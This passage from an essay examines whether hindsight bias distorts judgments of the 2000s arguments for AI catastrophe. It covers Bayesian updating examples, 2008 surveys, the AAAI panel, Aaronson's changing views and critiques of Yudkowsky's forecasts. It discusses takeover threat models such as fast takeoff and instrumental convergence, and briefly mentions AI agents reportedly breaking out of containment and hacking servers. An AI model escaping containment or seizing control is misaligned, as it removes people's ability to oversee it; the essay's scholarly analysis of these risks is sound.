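She also assumes that support is calibrated, meaning that of the claims evidence supports to 40 percent, 40 percent turn out to be true, and likewise at other levels. When she learns whether the claim is true, she multiplies the weight on each level of support by the chance of that outcome at that level, then divides each result by their total so the new weights add up to 1.

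| Support in 2008 | Weight before | Weight × chance of "true" | New weight if true | Weight × chance of "false" | New weight if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.49 | 0.557 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.250 | 0.27 | 0.307 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.667 | 0.12 | 0.136 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.000 | 0.88 | 1.000 |

If the claim proves true, her new estimate is

0.083 × 2% + 0.250 × 10% + 0.667 × 40% = about 29%

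If it proves false, it is

0.557 × 2% + 0.307 × 10% + 0.136 × 40% = about 10%

So if the claim comes true, the judge has to raise her estimate from 12 percent to 29 percent, because the outcome is relevant. But 29 percent is far from "obvious", and it still means that the evidence of 2008 made the claim more likely false than true. Her estimate can't rise above 40 percent, the highest level she took seriously to begin with. Someone who now says that the evidence of 2008 supported 90 percent can't justify that by the outcome alone, unless they thought the evidence might be that strong before they learned the outcome.

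The shift is much smaller if the claim proves false, because an unlikely claim was already expected to fail. If AI had stalled, this judge should have lowered their rating of the early evidence only slightly.

Dorst's formula gives the same result. When support is calibrated, the covariance equals the variance, or spread, of the possible support levels. Here the variance is 0.0208, and dividing it by 0.12 gives a rise of about 17 percentage points. A judge who is surer how strong the evidence was should therefore revise less. If she had considered only 10 and 14 percent possible, and thought them equally likely, learning that the claim was true would have raised her estimate from 12 percent to 12.3 percent.

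A similar idea applies in law. According to *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016), an outcome is good evidence in court to the extent that it was more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. In the example, the claim was twenty times as likely to be true at 40 percent support as at 2 percent, so learning that it was true multiplies the odds of the higher level relative to the lower by twenty.

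The rise from 12 to 29 percent also roughly triples the odds, which is within the range of shifts Fischhoff measured. So we can't tell from the size of a shift alone whether a judge is biased. We also need to know how unsure she had reason to be about the earlier evidence.

So far the judge has known for certain whether the claim is true. If she is only 50 percent sure that it is true, she can take a weighted average of the two results, a method due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

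0.5 × 29.3% + 0.5 × 9.6% = about 19%

If she were 90 percent sure of the claim, her estimate would be about 27 percent. If she were 12 percent sure, it would still be 12 percent, because she would be no more confident of the claim than she was at the start. How much she should revise her estimate depends on how sure she is that the claim has been vindicated. Her confidence in the claim also has to come from new evidence. If she is 50 percent sure only because she reread the arguments from the 2000s and found them persuasive, she would be counting the same arguments twice.

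### Why confirming one claim does less for the others

The calculation applies to one claim at a time. Learning that people can build smarter-than-human AI, the first claim in the early case, does not by itself justify an equal increase in confidence in the last claim, that catastrophe is likely, though a judge may be tempted to make one.

Suppose that the evidence of 2008 supported a 30 percent probability of catastrophe if people built such AI. Before the judge considers the outcome, she estimates that the evidence supported a 3.6 percent probability of catastrophe overall (12 percent of 30 percent). Once smarter-than-human AI proves possible, her estimate rises to about 8.8 percent (29.3 percent of 30 percent). Adding the full 17 points to the original 3.6 percent would give about 21 percent, more than twice the right figure.

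The judge might also mistake this 8.8 percent for the credence she should now have in catastrophe. If she knows that people can build such AI, and has learned nothing else relevant, that credence should be 30 percent.

When one claim is confirmed, the judge can justifiably become more confident in the others if they depend on the same way of reasoning. Hedden suggests that learning which hypotheses are true can teach us how to weigh simplicity against fit with the data. For AI, it might teach us how far to trust broad abstract arguments when most experts disagree. Suppose the judge thinks there is a one in three chance that such arguments are reliable. If they are, the evidence justified a 24 percent chance of smarter-than-human AI and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe given such AI. If they are not, the chances are 6 and 20 percent. The weighted averages are 12 and 30 percent, as before.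 When smarter-than-human AI proves possible, the chance that the arguments are reliable rises to two in three, and her estimate for catastrophe given such AI rises from 30 to 40 percent.

This works only to the extent that the claims share their reasoning. Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence was about what a sufficiently advanced system would tend to do, whenever somebody built one. Anyone could have accepted it while expecting AI to take a thousand years, so the speed of recent progress does little to confirm it. A higher estimate of the evidence's strength also doesn't show that any particular author judged it well, since in a large crowd of forecasters somebody will be right by luck.

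### When no revision is due

If a judge already knew exactly how strong the earlier evidence was, the outcome is no further evidence of its strength. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing a card from an ordinary deck. Drawing a red card is no reason to think that the chance of red was more than half. For the same reason, a lottery win doesn't show that the ticket was a good bet, so Hedden and the defenders of the strict rule can agree about lotteries. Nobody has exact odds like these for the early AI risk arguments.

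The judge also shouldn't revise upward if she thinks her assessment of the evidence was unrelated to the truth. Suppose she decides that she judges distant technologies so poorly that claims she rates at 40 percent come true no more often than claims she rates at 2 percent. The covariance is then zero, and she can't learn from AI's success which rating was right. Hedden mentions a case in which a demon systematically plants misleading evidence. In that case, learning that a claim is true should make the judge think that the evidence supported it less.

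The last condition affects everyone who now judges the early arguments. The judge in the example formed her starting weights without using the outcome. A real judge in 2026 already knows what AI can do, and may take the 40 percent possibility seriously only because she knows. If she then revises upward because AI succeeded, she counts that success twice. To avoid this, she needs starting weights that don't depend on knowing the outcome, and the best place to look for them is in what people wrote at the time.

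## What a careful observer in the 2000s could have known

Research papers, forecasts, an opinion survey, a report by leading AI researchers and many blog posts survive from the 2000s. They give a fairly clear picture of the field, but it is harder to tell from them how much a careful reader should have believed the early AI risk arguments.

### The state of AI around 2008

Anyone who looked into AI in 2008 soon learned that its founders had promised too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied such forecasts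 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, concluded that researchers had learned from these mistakes, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come within a few decades.

The early AI forecasts were not all as foolish as their reputation suggests. The most notorious comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the reporter was careless elsewhere in the article, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. So the failed forecasts came mostly from a few prominent optimists. These failures gave a reader in 2008 good reason to distrust confident dates,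 including distant ones.

Almost all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which were out of favour in the 2000s. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk from about 2014, the computer scientist Bart Selman recalled that many AI researchers had moved away from them and that nobody had predicted their comeback. The comeback began with papers that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2006, which showed how to train a network with many layers, called a deep belief network, one layer at a time. Their network misread 1.25 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 1.4 percent for a support vector machine, the more fashionable method. Specialists found this interesting, but an outsider had little reason to see it as a step towards superintelligence.

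Driverless cars were a more visible sign of progress. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised a race across the Mojave Desert in 2004, and no vehicle got further than about seven miles. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and a Stanford car called Stanley won. In 2007 six vehicles finished a course through mock city streets. An observer could reasonably have been impressed, but Selman later said Stanley had driven "blind", because robots of that period could not really see or hear. For fifty years, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply perception.

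The most specific case for expecting human-level AI this century came from trends in computer hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain, projected the trend in chip performance forward, and concluded in the late 1990s that affordable machines would match the brain in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar calculations in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected human-level AI by 2029 and a complete transformation of human life by 2045. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in 2009 that for most of the decade he had expected roughly human-level AI around 2025.

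One good objection to these calculations was that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might soon end. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin pointed out that on current trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within 15 years, and that the industry's plans covered perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished the review with the comment that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, so he evidently still holds his view despite the events that changed other people's minds.

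The other objection was that fast computers are no use if nobody knows how to program them to think. Yudkowsky himself held a version of this view. In a 2008 blog comment, he wrote that Moore's Law was no help at all in predicting when AI would arrive, because that depended on research breakthroughs that nobody could time. Selman later thought that Moravec had been closer to the truth. The main ideas behind deep learning dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. A reader in 2008 could have thought this possible, but had no demonstration of it.

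Most of the evidence that now makes people confident did not yet exist:

- AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image recognition contest convinced much of the field
- the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017
- scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into training it, which researchers established for language models in 2020
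- large language models that could hold a conversation, write a program or prove a theorem

In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a small neural network that predicted the next word of a text. People now see it as an ancestor of ChatGPT, but in 2008 it was one of many techniques for improving tasks such as speech recognition.

### What informed people said at the time

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom carried out the only survey of the decade that asked directly about extinction by superintelligent AI. In July 2008 they handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians, among others:

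| Cause | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Any cause | – | 19% |

The figures for AI killing at least a billion people and for AI killing everyone are the same, while the equivalent figures for nuclear war differ by a factor of ten. Participants seem to have imagined AI as a danger that would either kill everyone or kill far fewer than a billion people. They put nanotechnology weapons level with AI, so they did not regard AI as uniquely dangerous.

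People who attend a conference on catastrophic risks are likely to take such risks more seriously than most, and many of these participants specialised in dangers other than AI. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also mentioned unpacking bias (giving a higher total when causes are listed separately) and the availability heuristic (overrating whatever comes easily to mind).

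The survey didn't ask how likely it was that anyone would build superintelligent AI, so the 5 percent could reflect very different opinions. A participant who gave that answer might have thought such AI had a 50 percent chance of being built by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of causing extinction if it was, or a 10 percent chance of being built and a 50 percent chance of causing extinction.

Many AI researchers in the 2000s doubted that anyone would build human-level AI soon. In a 2006 poll at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent of respondents said it would take more than 50 years for machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said machines would never be able to.

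The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, considered the subject more formally. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Selman as his co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 leading researchers as participants, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team, and Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known figures in deep learning. It does not list Bostrom, Yudkowsky, or the three people who did most to revive neural networks, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun.

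Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that after months of discussion and a meeting in February 2009, the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that examined these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

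Horvitz and Selman's interim report is good evidence of what experts believed, but it does little to show whether they had good reasons. It gives no probabilities and doesn't explain why the scientists felt comfortable. It attributes the worries to lay people, futurists and science fiction authors, and mentions Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov but not Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Omohundro. The panel did review earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but it is impossible to tell whether its members considered the arguments about what an advanced system would want.

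The panel was most likely comfortable because research was moving slowly. According to Horvitz and Selman, AI scientists openly called progress "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress was a fair reason to doubt that smarter-than-human AI would come soon, but it has no bearing on whether such AI would be dangerous. Selman later recalled that the panel saw a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed too alarmist. Still, the panel's members didn't drop the subject. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that much longer project back to the panel.

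In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine read by many engineers, published a special report on the singularity. The word usually meant a coming transformation of human life by superhuman AI and other technologies. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued against the idea in *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), denying that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics arrive, while he, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers arrive.

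Nordmann also attacked the habit of extrapolating from past trends. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute directly from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that this kind of communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that they had ignored the real limit, which was how hard people had to concentrate to send each bit.

Quiggin made much the same complaint about slow progress outside computing. These were reasonable replies to Kurzweil, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not rely on technology in general accelerating. They were concerned with what would happen if somebody built a machine able to improve itself, and a reader of Nordmann's article pointed out in 2009 that his arguments barely addressed that question. *IEEE Spectrum* also printed more sympathetic essays, including one by Hanson, but someone who followed the public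 debate in 2008 would have seen many rebuttals of Kurzweil and very few rebuttals of the early AI risk arguments.

An observer could have read two general books on catastrophe by respected authors who worried about human extinction, though AI was not the main worry of either. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, but he worried mainly about biotechnology. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner mentioned superintelligent robots but concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism.

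### Scott Aaronson in 2008 and afterwards

Few sceptics of the 2000s left a detailed statement of their reasons and then said in public that they had been mistaken. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, did both. *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008) is a response to Kurzweil's book in which he gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the singularity:

1. Many easier questions would have to be answered before anyone could build human-level AI, and researchers didn't know how to answer those either. He called this the most important reason.
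2. The more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. The lack of a good counterargument today therefore means less for the far future.
3. There was little worth saying about the singularity, and other people were already saying it well. He thought it fine for a few people to devote their lives to it, as a few do to asteroid collisions.
4. The Doomsday Argument made him doubt a glorious future. It holds that we should expect to be fairly typical among all the humans who will ever live, which would be unlikely if vast numbers were still to come.
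5. He had worked in AI and found a field with exciting progress and a very long way to go.

He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for "black swans", meaning rare and unforeseen events. He was not convinced the singularity would come even by 2300.

Only Aaronson's fifth reason is really about how soon AI would arrive, and it is an impression. The first shows that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, and the third is about how he should use his time. The Doomsday Argument, if it works, makes an early catastrophe more likely. He said almost nothing about whether superhuman AI would be dangerous. He joked that he would salute machines with originality, humour and wit if they made humans obsolete.

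Readers objected straight away in the comments. Yudkowsky wrote that Aaronson was confusing his own ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off, and that aeroplanes and atomic energy had still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, said he could think of few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

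In *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008), Hanson agreed with Aaronson that programming AI by hand looked very hard and far off. But he thought that people would probably be able to scan a human brain and run it on a computer within about half a century. He thought this possibility deserved even more attention than global warming, and that few good academics studied it because most found it too silly. One reader of Hanson's post complained that Aaronson had not justified his timescale of "centuries". These criticisms didn't depend on hindsight, so a careful reader in 2008 could have seen that Aaronson's long timescale had weak support.

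Yudkowsky argued that nobody could predict the date well "one way or the other", which was a reason for Aaronson to spread his probability over a wide range of dates, not to expect AI soon. Aaronson reasons this way in mathematics. OpenAI has now proved that ω, a number that measures how fast computers can in principle multiply large matrices, is 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was pleased to have doubted the colleagues who felt sure that it was 2. He had no strong argument that they were wrong, but he saw that they had no strong argument either.

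Yudkowsky and Aaronson discussed the singularity on video in 2009. In the comments on *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson defended him against readers who found him pushy, and said that a know-it-all manner was no reason to ignore what someone said. He wrote that Yudkowsky's obsession would be sensible for anyone who believed that the singularity was near and that people's current actions had "even a fighting chance" of affecting it in predictable ways. When a commenter asked what human intelligence could do that computers were unlikely to do in the next 20 years, Aaronson answered, "Write your comment," which a language model could do well before the 20 years were up.

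Aaronson explained his change of mind in a 2025 post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In 2008, he recalled, he had followed most of his colleagues in considering the worries "comically premature", given how primitive AI was and how many other crises the world faced. He now thought governments should treat AI much more cautiously, and wrote that it would have been better to reach this position earlier, without needing "empirical reality" to force it on him. He was still less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, and still doubted that orthogonality holds in the sense that matters in practice.

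Aaronson still defended part of his earlier position. When a commenter said that ten more years of worrying would have achieved nothing, he agreed that "what exactly do you want me to do about it?" had been a fair question in 2008. He added that Yudkowsky's warnings may have brought the danger closer, because the attention they attracted contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. But he thought that by 2025 the question had straightforward answers, such as safety regulation and more research.

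Aaronson now thinks he should have believed more in 2008, but not that he should have acted very differently. Replies to his essay at the time support the first judgment. The second is at least consistent with what he wrote then, because in the 2008 essay he approved of a few people working on the problem, and in the 2009 comment he made concern depend on whether anyone could do something useful. His comparison between dwelling on Yudkowsky's mistakes about AI and dwelling on Churchill's mistakes about German rearmament may be weaker, since people remember Churchill's warnings because the war came.

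Aaronson's later memories match the 2008 essay less well. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that "twenty years ago" many sceptics found it implausible that a superintelligence would burst out of a hacker's basement without warning. They said there would first be signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AIs solving the Millennium Prize problems, and that would be the time to panic. He wrote that an honest sceptic should be alarmed now that these signs have appeared.

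In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson did not name any event that would change his mind, nor did he object to the idea of a sudden takeover from a basement. He mentioned P versus NP, one of the Millennium Prize problems, only as an example of a question too hard to attack directly. A commenter on the 2009 video did propose an early sign of the singularity, a car that could drive its owner downtown in rush hour.

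Aaronson was describing what many people used to say, and they may well have said it in conversations that nobody wrote down. But the signs he remembers are strikingly close to the news of 2026. In August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he had written that people were once ridiculed for predicting that AIs would break out and hack into servers. The sceptics may have laughed at that prediction and also agreed that it would be alarming if it came true. Hindsight may also have made their old position seem tidier than it was. The 2008 essay is better evidence of what sceptics thought in 2008 than his later recollection.

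### Why the reconstruction stays uncertain

Even a complete collection of the period's documents would be a biased sample of opinion, because people with nothing exciting to predict tend not to publish predictions. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon human-level AI might come. He suspected that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write about the question.

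Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. About 70 percent came from three groups: the founders of the field, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with Yudkowsky's institute had assembled the collection. Muehlhauser, who had run the institute before joining Open Philanthropy, thought that people with other social connections might have found quite different forecasts.

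Knowledge of the outcome also affects which documents people look for. The deep belief network papers belong in any account of AI in 2006 because deep learning later succeeded. If brain emulation or hand-written rules had succeeded, historians would cite other papers from that year, and those would look just as prophetic. The blogger jefftk (2026) noted in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that he had only ever seen people cite Good's paper for its one paragraph on the intelligence explosion. Similarly, Quiggin looked up his old review because it bore on a current debate about AI and economic growth, and was surprised to find he had written it in 2005.

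People never wrote down many of the reasons for their opinions. An AI researcher in 2008 knew from daily experience how often vision programs failed, and had no reason to write an essay about it. The AAAI panel discussed its subject for months and published a few pages. If Hanson was right that academics avoided the subject because it seemed silly, we can infer little about the quality of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments from the lack of scholarly replies. Scholars may have had good objections that they never bothered to publish, or they may never have read the arguments.

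Muehlhauser tried to avoid these problems by imagining himself in the 1950s and 1960s and asking whether the optimists would have convinced him. Some sceptical sources were available at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. At the same event John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who did not claim to be an expert on computers, listened to Minsky and another leading optimist and was not persuaded. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected it to be worthless, but after reading it he decided that it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

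He concluded he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to them. He thought he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours of serious study. But he admitted he could never know what it was like to read Dreyfus without knowing how the next 50 years went. He might have misunderstood the critique, assumed the experts had an answer to it, or never read it, since a philosopher criticising famous computer scientists would not have seemed promising.

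It is even harder to say what a reader in 2008 would have concluded after more study. Forty hours with AI textbooks and researchers would probably have made a reader more doubtful that smarter-than-human AI was coming soon. The same time spent on Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky might have made that reader more worried about what such AI would do. The result would have depended on the reading list, and anyone who draws one up now already knows which authors turned out to matter.

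*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a simpler test from Aaronson's post of the same name. Aaronson imagined sending the news of recent weeks back 20 years, and decided he would have agreed that it looked like the start of a singularity. He is probably right, but this tests how people in 2006 would have reacted to the events of 2026, and they had to judge the arguments without that news.

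### Which credences fit the evidence

For the first claim in the early case, that people could build smarter-than-human AI this century, the opinions of the time can be turned into rough numbers. Suppose Aaronson's "centuries or millennia" means that there was an even chance of human-level AI within 500 years, and that the chance was the same every year. The probability of getting it in the 92 years from 2008 to 2100 is then

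1 − 0.5^(92/500) = about 12%

If success has an even chance of coming within 1,000 years, and the yearly chance is constant, the probability of success within 92 years is about 6 percent. Aaronson expected a long slog, which makes early success less likely than this, but he also allowed for black swans, which make it more likely. Even a firm sceptic therefore had trouble justifying a probability much below 5 percent, since human brains show that matter can be intelligent, Aaronson himself accepted that the singularity was compatible with the known laws of physics, and technology can change a great deal in 92 years.

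At the other end, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in 1977 that the necessary work would take "five to 500 years". If a reader in 2008 counted that range from their own year and gave each doubling of the waiting time the same probability, the chance by 2100 would be about 63 percent, since there are 6.6 doublings between 5 and 500 years and 4.2 between 5 and 92. If the reader counted from 1977 instead, and allowed for the 31 years already passed without success, it would be about 50 percent. Hanson's view of brain emulation also implies a figure above one half. A probability of 90 percent was much harder to defend, because no existing method clearly led to human-level AI, most experts were doubtful, and earlier confident forecasts had failed.

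A careful reader could therefore have defended any probability from about 5 to 60 percent for the first claim. Someone today who thinks the 2008 evidence may have supported 40 percent isn't necessarily showing hindsight bias, since informed people held such views in 2008. But these figures are for the whole century. The evidence for smarter-than-human AI within 20 years was far weaker and rested mostly on the hardware forecasts.

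To judge the last claim, that catastrophe is likely, a reader also had to consider what would happen if people built such AI. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had given plausible reasons to expect trouble, and hardly anyone had published a detailed reply. But nobody had a system on which to test those reasons, and designers might notice dangerous behaviour early and correct it. A reader could have put the chance of catastrophe, given such AI, anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying this by the range for the first claim, 5 to 60 percent, gives an overall probability of catastrophe this century between about 0.5 and 30 percent. The Oxford median of 5 percent, for the narrower outcome of extinction, lies well inside that range.

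None of these figures makes catastrophe likely. Even a reader who gave smarter-than-human AI a 60 percent chance would have needed to be more than 83 percent sure that it would end in catastrophe for the overall probability to exceed one half. That meant accepting nearly all of Yudkowsky's reasoning about fast takeoff and unfriendly AI, which had no experimental support in 2008. The range for catastrophe is also less reliable than the range for the first claim, because dozens of people had published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, while the best evidence of people's views on extinction is one informal survey of conference guests.

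## How later graders have scored the early forecasts

A grader can check early forecasts against what happened instead of reconstructing what the evidence supported in 2008. Few early forecasts about AI came with a date or a probability, so the grader has to decide which statements count as forecasts, what they meant and which later events bear on them. This method is less objective than it sounds because the grader makes those decisions already knowing how AI turned out.

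The two most extensive assessments come from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who examined Yudkowsky's record in 2022, and 1a3orn, a pseudonymous blogger who in 2023 scored Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Both were critical of Yudkowsky, but other readers of the same material thought he had done well.

### Garfinkel's six examples

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel worried that people were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that they should give it no more weight than the view of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time. He gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence or a failure to learn from it:

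1. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result.
2. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
3. In the debate with Hanson he was confident that AI would advance suddenly, in one small project, without much computing power.
4. By the early 2010s he was treating the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive.
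5. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave.
6. He had never publicly taken these mistakes into account, as far as Garfinkel knew.

Only the 2001 forecast and the debate with Hanson bear directly on the AI risk arguments of the 2000s. The 2001 forecast is easy to grade because it gave a range of dates, and it failed. But Yudkowsky called it "only a guess" that depended on funding, and he attached no probability to the range. If he was 70 percent sure, he would miss three such ranges in ten even if he were well calibrated.

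Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. A list of selected misses doesn't show how often a forecaster was right. Someone who makes 20 forecasts and gets 70 percent right has six misses, and so does someone who makes 200 and gets 97 percent right.

After a long argument in the comments, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and got the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He used the examples that came to mind first. When he realised he couldn't defend them as representative, he dropped that claim and added warnings instead of doing a full count. He now thought it fair to call his main thesis "importantly under-supported", and said he might drop the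 example about coherence arguments.

### Being wrong and being too sure

Garfinkel's most useful point still holds despite these concessions. On AI risk, he said that Yudkowsky was much more confident than his arguments justified at the time, not that he was necessarily wrong. Yudkowsky remembers giving doom a probability of around 50 percent in those years. Whether that was too high depends on the evidence he had then, not on whether the catastrophe happens.

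A grader can therefore assess this kind of overconfidence only by examining the reasons. Garfinkel found four main reasons given for a sudden takeoff in the debate with Hanson: a person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte; the brain does not look very complicated next to a computer operating system; a small difference in design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, who do no science; and natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. Garfinkel's reply to the genome point, which anyone could have made in 2008, was that a short program might be enough to specify a system with human abilities, while training that system still took enormous computing power.

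Garfinkel's account of Yudkowsky's prediction is less careful. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 1 followed by 20 zeros) in little more than a week once the AI developed nanotechnology. But in a passage Garfinkel quoted in a footnote, Yudkowsky said this figure "doesn't sound right" except for the very last stage, which would come after some years of work. That is still an extreme forecast, as Garfinkel says, but it leaves people much more time to notice what is happening.

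Garfinkel later narrowed his claim, saying it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to give a fast takeoff a very high probability, because its supporters had not answered many possible objections. Part of his evidence is that people later published such objections and changed some minds. A reader in 2008 did not have those articles, but unlike the evidence from AlexNet, such objections don't depend on a new discovery, and Hanson was already raising several. The narrower claim seems right, but it rules out only very high confidence in a fast takeoff, so it is no criticism of a reader who gave one a 30 percent chance.

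### The replies to Garfinkel

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's successes, including many ideas that other researchers now accept. Ngo argued that most people have no record of failed big claims because they never made any, and wrote that for someone exploring a new subject, "a mixed track record is the price of entry." He also thought that hindsight bias was making people underrate Yudkowsky, because the arguments are now so familiar that it is hard to appreciate how difficult they were to invent, or how many foolish things other people would have said in his position.

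Hindsight bias can therefore harm an early author's reputation as well as help it. But Ngo's point is mainly about originality, and Garfinkel replied that an original thinker may still give unreliable probabilities. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought this mattered little because we mostly need such thinkers to tell us which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, because the probability affects how much other work is worth. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic makes a difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, that work keeps more than half its value.

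Other critics complained that Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky in his forties by what he had written at about twenty. One compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, and Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel answered that people don't usually found an organisation and spend years working on the thesis of a high-school essay. The forecast is still part of Yudkowsky's record even though he disowned it, but being wrong about something else in 1999 doesn't weaken an argument he published in 2008.

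The writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, thought that Garfinkel had misread the history of AI. He described deep learning as very simple programs that work in many fields, absorb whole specialities as minor variants, improve greatly through small changes to the code, and become steadily more agent-like as computing power increases. Gwern considered this a fair summary of what Yudkowsky had expected. Generality was disputed in 2008, and Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. But Gwern's summary also includes a huge increase in computing power, which Yudkowsky had said AI would not need. Leaving out the parts of an old view that don't fit makes it easy to describe the present in a way that sounds like that view.

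Gwern also argued that the growth of AI safety as a field should count in Yudkowsky's favour, since so many people have moved towards his position. Garfinkel replied by imagining somebody who, in 2020, gave a 50 percent probability to full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but to much less than 50 percent. That person may have noticed something important and still have been badly overconfident.

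### One debate, scored item by item

A grader can avoid choosing only misses by settling on a document first and then scoring whatever it contains. 1a3orn did this with *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages. It collects their blog posts from 2008, the transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, and a 2013 report by Yudkowsky.

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to build better tools, over and over, and plans to emerge suddenly and "take over the world". He then described a real team that had come close to trying this, Douglas Engelbart's group, which in the 1960s built computer tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 the group showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded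 that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small AI project should be different. Yudkowsky thought it would be different because an AI could rewrite itself.

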